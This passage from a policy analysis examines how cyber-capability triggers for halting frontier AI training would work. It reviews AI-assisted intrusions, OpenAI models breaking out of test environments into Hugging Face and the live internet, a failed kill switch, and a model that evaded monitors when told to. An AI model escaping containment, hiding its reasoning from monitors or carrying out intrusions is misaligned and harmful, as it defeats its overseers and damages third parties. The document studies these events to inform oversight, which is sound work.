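| Fifth | 30% | 25 points | 5 points |

The trigger fires at the second model against a fixed baseline but never fires against a moving one, even though beginners end up succeeding six times as often. Measuring percentage increases would obscure the trend even further, because the first model doubles the success rate while the fifth raises it by only a fifth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for cyberattacks but requires it to be measured as an absolute increase, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

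A trigger whose baseline rises with existing tools can still fire if one model is much better than everything before it, as GPT-6 Astra was on the Zero Energy range. But GPT-6 Astra's score there was perfect, so once it was on sale, GPT-6.2 Astra could not improve on the baseline. A developer can therefore avoid the trigger by releasing models in small steps or by waiting for a competitor to release first. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but they raise the baseline permanently.

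*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also warns that each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The post *Marginal risk is BS* goes further and dismisses the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. That seems too strong, because without some comparison nobody could distinguish a dangerous model from a search engine.

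The companies word their baselines very differently. In 2025 Amazon's cyber threshold referred to material uplift over "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". That phrase has no date, so the baseline moves over time, whether or not Amazon intended it to. Microsoft's baseline explicitly included the open-weight models available at the time. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, but could relax its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

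Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have equally capable models, an attacker could use either one, so neither model meets the test. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to a case in which someone worked at different asbestos mines and was exposed to a fatal dose several times over. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

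OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide which dangers to track. An outcome must be impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of, for example, 2021. Under this wording, a lower price or a larger number of attacks would count as new. The Critical cyber level has no baseline, so competitors' models did not affect OpenAI's conclusion about Astra in August 2026. But another clause lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the competitor. The halt at Critical lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so such a release could in principle shorten it.

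### Choosing a baseline

The argument for moving baselines is serious. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, a halt at one company is a heavy burden on that company and may protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard doesn't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that developers may be unable to keep to it while others ignore it. European railways and other transport systems have long used a moving baseline, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But regulators have already accepted the transport systems used for comparison, whereas an AI developer may be comparing its model with one that nobody approved.

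The claim that a second dangerous model makes no difference also depends on conditions that often don't hold. Attackers must know about the first model and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models must not be more useful together than separately. A company would also have to measure a competitor's model accurately, though it already finds its own hard to assess. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the idea that new models should be compared with every available model, because some widely distributed ones already lack sufficient safeguards and can cause significant harm.

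For a training halt, the better choice is a fixed baseline or a condition that doesn't need a baseline, like OpenAI's Critical level. The availability of other models is relevant to whether one company should stop alone or only together with its competitors, but it shouldn't affect whether the threshold has been crossed. A fixed baseline can still allow for ordinary change if an outside body updates it on a published schedule, adding new conventional tools but never AI models.

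That rule will get harder to apply as hacking tools and language models merge. The systems from DARPA's 2025 final are free security tools with language models built in. Cybersecurity Dive reported that their teams had used them to find another 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. A drafter could include such a tool in the baseline with its language model switched off, but most of the finalists' systems would then be little more than fuzzers.

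## AI-found flaws and AI-run intrusions measured against the proposed triggers

Since 2024, AI agents have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and done much of the work in real break-ins. Whether any of these cases would have set off a trigger depends on how much the AI did on its own and how much damage followed. The published accounts usually describe the AI's work in detail, but give far less detail about the people who directed it and almost none about losses.

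### Flaws found for defenders in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, a Google agent called Big Sleep, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team that looks for software flaws, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

The team had narrowed the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code, throwing out the trivial ones, and asking the agent to look for similar unfixed problems. The agent's first test failed for an unrelated reason, so it wrote another, which crashed the program. The team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable but didn't report a working exploit. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard about it, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

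A fuzzer then ran for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same flaw. Google Project Zero cautioned that this fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and that one written for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as the agent.

Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025. According to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers knew about this one, and the agent found it with a tip from Google's threat intelligence staff. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that the company refused to share any details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agent searched a huge program or confirmed a suspicion the staff already had.

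XBOW, a startup, tested its hacking agent on HackerOne, a marketplace where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their live systems. The agent reached first place in the US ranking, and XBOW (2025) announced that August that it had done so globally. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* breaks down nearly 1,060 submissions. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303, mostly without fixing them. They marked 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as merely "informative" and 36 as not applicable. Most of the rest were waiting for a decision. These counts don't fit the post's claim that companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

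XBOW's staff helped compile the list of permitted targets and reviewed every report before submitting it, as HackerOne's rules required. Separate checks confirmed each flaw, for example by opening the website in an automated browser to see whether the attack had worked. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW as saying there were "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that can scan thousands of websites at once may have beaten people on volume without matching the best of them on hard targets.

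### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) gave the first detailed account of an AI agent working through a criminal campaign. One criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

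Claude scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for vulnerable ones, helped break in, and rewrote malicious code that security software had caught. It then analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. The criminal supplied a file listing preferred methods, a way to rank targets, and a cover story about authorised security testing.

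Anthropic has given two accounts of how independently Claude worked in this campaign. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". By then Anthropic was presenting a newer campaign as the first of its kind, which gave it a reason to play down the older one. Both accounts could be accurate if Claude worked at every stage while a person kept deciding what to do next.

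Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets, told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. After that, their main role was to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes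 reviewing its work.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have had little to check the account against. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists the campaign but attributes it more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" group. Anthropic also sells the AI that its report recommends to defenders. None of this makes the account false, but the 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company doesn't explain how it measured effort.

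### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

Some people suspected hype. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Marcus, quoted a sceptic who didn't doubt some of the results but complained that the test conditions and "what role humans played" were unclear. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, but its ranges were weakly defended at the time, and the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

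The most careful outside review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI examined exploit development and flaw-finding separately. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

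Part of the public argument came from confusing two versions of the model. Several testers had used an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that went to outside organisations in April was much stronger. Scores on some of the older tests were also too close to the maximum to show the difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and people who suddenly search much more for flaws will find more of them with almost any decent tool. A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already pointed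 the model to the right piece of code.

curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, provided a tougher test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw.

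Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. If Epoch AI is right, earlier models may have met the flaw-finding half of the discovery threshold without anyone announcing it, and the jump in April was mainly in the other half, writing exploits.

### Attacks in 2026

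Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it on a large scale. Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

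Google's investigators had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model, so they inferred the AI's role from the exploit. Its code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. That is good circumstantial evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that a model also helped find the flaw, because it was a logic error, which language models can spot and fuzzers usually miss.

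Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, gives a much longer list of cases and covers December 2025 to August 2026. In the case closest to an attack run mainly by AI, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, and AI agents did "nearly all of the work". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeated this figure without independent confirmation.

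Another Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using one successful method and adapting it slightly for each target. Some of the agents probed and exploited live web applications without supervision. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. The same criminal had earlier stolen data from another victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

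A group that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested the group's malicious software against security products and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it. Models had barely improved at evading detection in Irregular's tests, but these agents could retry any number of times before an attack began. People still chose each target. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

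AI agents working for a Chinese-speaking group searched continuously for flaws in network appliances and security software. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several others in its own lab. CyberScoop attributes the operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic's less striking account says that two of the operators were students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job.

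The best candidate for novice uplift is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine that found a political movement's supporters by name.

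Anthropic treats the activist as an example of AI turning "low-level" attackers into serious ones. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it concluded that the ability to organise many agents now distinguishes dangerous users better than technical skill does. The activist could evidently build fairly elaborate software with a model, but neither finding shows what the activist or the banned users could have done without one.

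### Weaknesses in encryption

AI has also made some of the cryptography that protects data easier to attack. RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had cut the cost of forging signatures for old 1024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

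Earlier in the year, a researcher at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack halved the effective key size. For a key that took 2¹²⁸ steps to break, that would reduce the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, to 2⁶⁴ steps. HAWK was still a candidate in a standards contest, which is the best time to find such a weakness.

On 2 December, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the three bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

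The proposed triggers don't fit a faster factoring method well, because they refer to exploits, intrusions and attacks on systems. Such a method is a mathematical result that would affect every product using RSA keys. No simple patch would fix the problem, because everyone would have to move to longer keys or a different cryptographic method. A model that broke 2048-bit RSA would be far more dangerous than one that found a few browser flaws, but under the Athens wording, for example, someone would have to argue that the factoring method counted as a zero-day before the trigger applied.

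### The cases against the triggers

The table compares each case with the Beijing wording and the three threshold levels. Novice uplift counts as met only if an unskilled person achieved something they could not have done without the model. An attack can count as end-to-end even if a person chose the target, but the network must have been defended.

"Not met" means only that the case, as described, falls short. The same model might have done more in other hands.

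| Case | Beijing wording | Novice uplift | Expert-level discovery | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Not met: no attack | Not met: experts ran it | Not met: no working exploit reported | Not met: no intrusion |
| Big Sleep, 2025 | Not met: no attack | Not met: experts ran it | Undecidable: Google withheld the details | Not met: no intrusion |
| XBOW, 2025 | Undecidable: it stopped at proving flaws, so possible losses are unknown | Not met: experts built and checked it | Met: companies accepted 433 reports on live systems | Not met: it stopped at proving flaws |
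| Data extortion, 2025 | Undecidable: no figures for payments or losses | Undecidable: the criminal's own skill is unknown | Not met: no unknown flaws reported | Undecidable: Anthropic describes the human role in two ways |
| State-linked espionage, 2025 | Undecidable: "autonomously" has no definition, and losses are unknown | Not met: a well-resourced group | Undecidable: the flaws may not have been new | Not met: people approved the key steps |
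| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Undecidable: no result on well-defended systems | Undecidable: access was restricted | Met: exploited zero-days in major systems and browsers | Undecidable: the ranges it finished were weakly defended |
| Criminals' zero-day, 2026 | Not met: people planned the campaign | Not met: established criminals | Undecidable: Google inferred the AI's role from the code | Not met: the attack may never have begun |
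| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Undecidable: losses are unknown | Undecidable: the operators' skill is unknown | Not met: the theft relied on access already gained | Undecidable: people may have handled the initial break-in |
| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | Undecidable: losses are unknown | Not met: an experienced criminal | Not met: the agents reused one method | Undecidable: some agents worked unsupervised, but a person ran the campaign |
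| Russian state-linked espionage, 2026 | Not met: people directed the intrusions | Not met: a state-linked group | Not met: mostly familiar methods | Not met: people directed the intrusions |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Not met: people took part in the intrusions | Undecidable: some were students, but at least one had training | Met: agents found unknown flaws and wrote exploits | Not met: people took part in the intrusions |
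| Activist, 2026 | Undecidable: exposing political opinions may or may not be "equivalent harm" | Undecidable: no comparison without AI | Undecidable: the activist may have found the flaw | Undecidable: agents ran for long periods, but one person set their tasks |
| RSA findings, 2026 | Not met: research | Not met: cryptographers took part | Undecidable: a mathematical weakness may not count as a flaw | Not met: no intrusion |

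Of the 52 verdicts, 3 are "met", 27 are "not met" and 22 are "undecidable". All three "met" verdicts are for expert-level discovery. Half of the verdicts on the eight hostile operations are "undecidable".

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. The 2025 espionage campaign would count as an end-to-end attack if a brief approval isn't considered direction. XBOW's success would not count under a stricter threshold that covered only hardened critical systems. The verdict on the Chinese-speaking group depends entirely on Anthropic's account.

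### Why so many cases are undecidable

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The espionage operators did 10 to 20 per cent of the work by effort, perhaps less by time, but made all of the decisions that Anthropic considered critical. An approval that takes ten seconds is a tiny share of the work, but the attack can't continue without it. It might be more useful to measure how long an attack would continue without its operators. Anthropic's 2026 report has some evidence of this kind, such as agents that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, and scheduled jobs that copied victims' files with no human involvement. Even in those campaigns, people usually kept control of which targets to attack and what to do with the stolen data.

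Developers could settle some of this from their own records, which contain the time and wording of each instruction. A regulator could require them to publish the number of human interventions in each attack and the longest stretch without one. The records would not include anything done with other tools or with a model running on the attackers' own machines.

Information about losses is even scarcer. Anthropic knows what the extortionist demanded because Claude wrote the notes, but its report doesn't give the amount anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total would be $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Their losses could be much larger if they include rebuilding systems and dealing with lawsuits, or close to zero if the victims refused to pay and the criminal gave up. Victims also have reason to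 keep quiet, since customers and investors may leave when they hear about a break-in.

The harm from espionage has no obvious monetary value. A stolen list of 300,000 identity records might never cost anyone money, or it might help an intelligence service blackmail officials for years. The Beijing statement presumably includes the phrase "equivalent harm" to cover such cases, but someone would have to decide how much financial loss a stolen secret is equivalent to.

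Attribution takes time, and a regulator deciding whose training to halt needs to identify the model used in an attack, whereas police look for the people who carried it out. Google said it didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini, but it did not name the model they had used. The activist had agents compare findings from different AI models, so several developers might have shared responsibility. Attribution is also harder when attackers steal a customer's access to a model, because their activity appears under that customer's name.

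Investigations can also finish too late to be useful. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and published its findings in November. The September 2026 report includes activity from as early as December 2025. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, so models could easily advance a whole level before a trigger based on published accounts of real attacks was met.

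Real attacks alone are therefore a poor basis for a trigger. Tests have many faults, but the tester knows which model is running, what help it received and whether it succeeded. A regulator could use real attacks to check the tests. If criminals repeatedly used a model to do something it had failed to do in testing, the tests would be underestimating the model, either because they were badly designed or because the elicitation was too weak.

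### The models the attackers used

Anthropic found that the cyberattackers in its 2026 report had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and partly credited their safeguards. This is only modest evidence that the safeguards work, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects and had restricted access to Mythos Preview.

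A halt to frontier training during that period would have left those weaker models in use, and attackers could have kept improving their software for coordinating agents, some of which is free to download. A halt could only limit what attackers can use later, when today's most capable models become ordinary products or open-weight developers catch up with them.

The report also weakens the case for making autonomy part of every threshold. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes", and writes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The Beijing wording would not cover those attacks, however much damage they did. An autonomy requirement makes more sense in a trigger for halting training, because a model might launch attacks from inside the laboratory without being directed to. The cases in the table provide no evidence about that danger, because in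 all of them somebody had asked the AI to look for flaws or break in.

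## What happened when OpenAI's models reached its cyber threshold

In August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, a different OpenAI model came close enough to the company's highest cyber threshold to raise the question of a halt. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown that followed as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The slowdown is the best evidence so far of how a cyber trigger works inside a company that wants to keep training.

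### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tells the company to "halt further development" once a model reaches the Critical level, roughly the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, an appendix included a standard for the High level but none for Critical, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and by then it already suspected that a model had reached Critical.

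The framework is unclear about what should happen while OpenAI is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold. The halt applies to models that reach it. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach it, a separate passage requires extra safeguards during development but doesn't mention a halt. The framework also calls for OpenAI's internal advisory group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A manager who wanted to keep most of the training going could cite these provisions.

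### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They also got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). The company also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools in jobs that might reach the internet. It then restored these jobs one by one as it judged them safe.

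Neither decision depended on the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated Sol as High and didn't designate the prototype Critical. The framework already described this kind of danger at the High level, warning that a model able to work alone for long periods and get around OpenAI's containment could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But at that level the framework requires safeguards, not a halt.

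The framework also ties most of its testing to deployment. It covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it lets the company choose a point during development at which to test a model. A research prototype can still go untested because nobody plans to deploy it. The rules therefore may not have covered the model that did the damage. The trigger was set off by Astra, which had no part in the break-in.

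Before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and getting out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this from the company's technical account of the incident, published on 26 August.

### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and said so publicly the next day, when the test results were only a few days old. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the word used in the framework was "halt".

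On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Forlini (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons, and linked it to the commitment in the framework about Critical models.

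The dates make that connection doubtful. The announcement gives no start date but describes the two weeks in the past tense. If they were over by 18 August, they began by 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. The break-in is therefore the more likely cause, although the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The finding about Astra clearly led to two narrower measures, the strictest security for work on Astra and monitoring whenever it used tools.

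Detectors first check a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A model could therefore have up to an hour before anyone stopped it, which is a long time given that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the AI Security Institute's hardest range took little more than five hours.

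OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than updating it, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of it. If inference took half of a training run's computing and OpenAI monitored all of it, the run would need about 10 per cent more computing. That is a significant amount, but much less than would be lost by leaving the chips idle.

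| Activity | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using tools that might reach the internet | After the July break-in | Job by job over the following weeks |
| RL on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks, probably from early August or before | Apparently by 18 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | As each job moved to the new controls; many were still paused on 18 August |
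| Largest planned frontier RL run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | During August | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Training run in which an agent reached the internet | After the escape on 20 September | Never; OpenAI planned a new run instead |
| All other training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Some time after the escape; announced on 25 September | 1 October |

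The August announcements mention no pause in pretraining, and OpenAI continued its work on customers' products.

The training run that resumed on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, which were meant to be more capable than the version suspected of reaching the threshold. Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. In the same announcement, it said the model's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It released Astra on 3 September, at first restricting the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

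OpenAI supported the release with tests of both misuse and misbehaviour. In attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. An attacker with ten independent tries at Astra's refusal rate would get at least one request past it 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰), though OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. These tests copied the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had most reason to train against, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar temptations.

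Monitoring, one of the main reasons for allowing training to resume, had also become less reliable when it was most needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to write incriminating things there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen no sign of Astra doing this uninstructed in a way that made it less safe than Sol overall.

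### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had meant the agent to see only a stored copy of the web. The company stopped that run and then, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and its own testers had attacked the system further. OpenAI gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

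The monitoring worked fairly well. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that an alert was raised within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers 3 minutes later. OpenAI decided never to restart the affected run, even though the run's scoring already penalised escapes, and planned a new one with more alignment training. The company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

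OpenAI has since cut off live internet access for frontier models during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). By November, the company could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure excludes the time before someone gives the order. In September, the alert took about 18 minutes to reach a person.

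This was the broadest of OpenAI's pauses, and no capability threshold triggered it. OpenAI's safety argument depended on two assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first was wrong because the network restrictions had a gap. The gap came to light just over three weeks after 28 August, when OpenAI restarted the largest run, having judged its training environment secure enough.

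### How the five parts held up

OpenAI applied the condition strictly, although it could have cited the vagueness of "many" and Irregular's more cautious findings to argue that the condition hadn't been met. It also added precautions within a day of getting preliminary evidence, weeks before it had proof.

OpenAI's own staff tested Astra, and its leaders had the final say on both the danger and the safeguards. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined how the models had behaved in the July incident, and OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but the framework gives none of these outsiders a veto. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

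OpenAI was judging its own models, but it didn't deny the problem. The finding of 7 August embarrassed a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and it slowed a flagship product. The formal "Critical" designation on 1 September did much less harm, because by then the largest run had restarted and the release was two days away, and the designation no longer threatened either. An outside body might have reached the same conclusions on the same dates, but nobody can know. The warnings OpenAI missed before July are a reason to doubt that it would always notice in time.

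OpenAI's August pause covered much less than "further development". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* described it as "narrower than the word implies". OpenAI had a decent reason to keep some training going. Teaching a model to respect security boundaries is itself further development, and a complete stop would have halted that work on Astra before it was finished. The company also wanted evidence from small runs before it risked a large one. But the same training can make a model better at hacking, and an outsider can't tell from a blog post which runs were for safety and which for capability.

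The condition for resuming was so easy to meet that the clause required little or no halt, and OpenAI stopped more than its own rule demanded. When OpenAI announced the finding on 7 August, it also listed stricter controls such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model. If that list counts as specifying a Critical standard, the clause required a halt of less than a day. If the clause took effect only with the formal designation on 1 September, it required no halt, because OpenAI already considered its safeguards sufficient.

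Twenty-seven days passed between "cannot rule out" and release: 21 until the largest run restarted, 4 more until the designation and another 2 until the launch. OpenAI had started strengthening its security after the July incident, so it had at least 44 days to prepare, counting from its public disclosure on 21 July. That might be enough time to isolate a set of computers and test the isolation. It is very little time to find out whether a new kind of model behaves well over long tasks, and the framework doesn't set a minimum.

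### Worked or waived?

There is a fairly strong case that the trigger worked. OpenAI described a dangerous capability years before any model had it, recognised it when it appeared, and spent money and time on precautions that it might otherwise have postponed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed delay. On that view, a good trigger should produce a partial halt that ends when the safeguards are ready, as OpenAI's did, and the company's smaller runs and safety tests are part of the remedy.

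The opposite reading is that OpenAI waived its promise, because it had written "halt" but only slowed down. It restarted its most ambitious run before it had finished deciding whether the existing model was Critical, and it released that model two days after deciding. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the August measures a good first step. But in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he said he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

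The threshold's contribution was a set of security requirements for Astra that determined which jobs could run. The July break-in had probably already caused the two-week RL pause, and the September pause followed a containment failure. Saying that the threshold worked therefore gives it too much credit, but saying that OpenAI waived it is probably too harsh, because the clause was so easy to satisfy that there was little to waive. The security requirements are useful, but they only set conditions on training, and people who support a halt usually want a trigger that can stop it.

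OpenAI could have made this much easier to judge by publishing its Critical standard, with tests that outsiders could repeat, before restarting the large run. In its August announcements, it promised "stronger isolation" and more monitoring but did not say what would count as failing. Pressure from employees may have partly made up for the lack of a clearer rule. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

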